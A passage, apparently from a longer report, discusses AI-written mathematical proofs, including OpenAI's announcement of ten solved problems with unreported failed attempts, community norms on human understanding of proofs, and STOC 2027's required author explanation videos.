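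The published successes don't show how often this happens. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. The main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown confirming that it had tried and failed to solve other major problems. Those failures do not affect the ten proofs. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI-written proofs people have since understood well enough to use in new work, which would be more relevant here than the number of failed attempts.

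### Making authors show that they understand

Mathematicians used to be able to assume that whoever wrote a proof understood it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, describes this as one of the field's most important norms. It notes that people can now get arguments from an AI that they can't follow, and asks how human understanding can remain part of publishing a result. Mathematicians can discuss AI-generated papers such as OpenAI's 722 on the forum MathHelm (2026). Gubinelli (2026), in *A living scientific record*, argues that the important work in mathematics is shifting from establishing facts to turning them into concepts that people can understand and share.

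STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned this concern into rules. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665. The increase doesn't prove that authors understand less, since AI may also help people who know the field well write more papers.

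Each submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. The *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to make the slides and organise the talk, but an author has to appear and present it, and the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

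The recorded talk is one of the few attempts to check whether people have learned something from an AI's reasons and can explain it themselves. It is an imperfect test, because someone could rehearse a script they only half understand. The committee worries about authors who can't answer basic questions at the conference, but a recorded talk doesn't test this because nobody asks the speaker questions. An author who had learned from the proof should be able to say what would go wrong if one of its assumptions changed.
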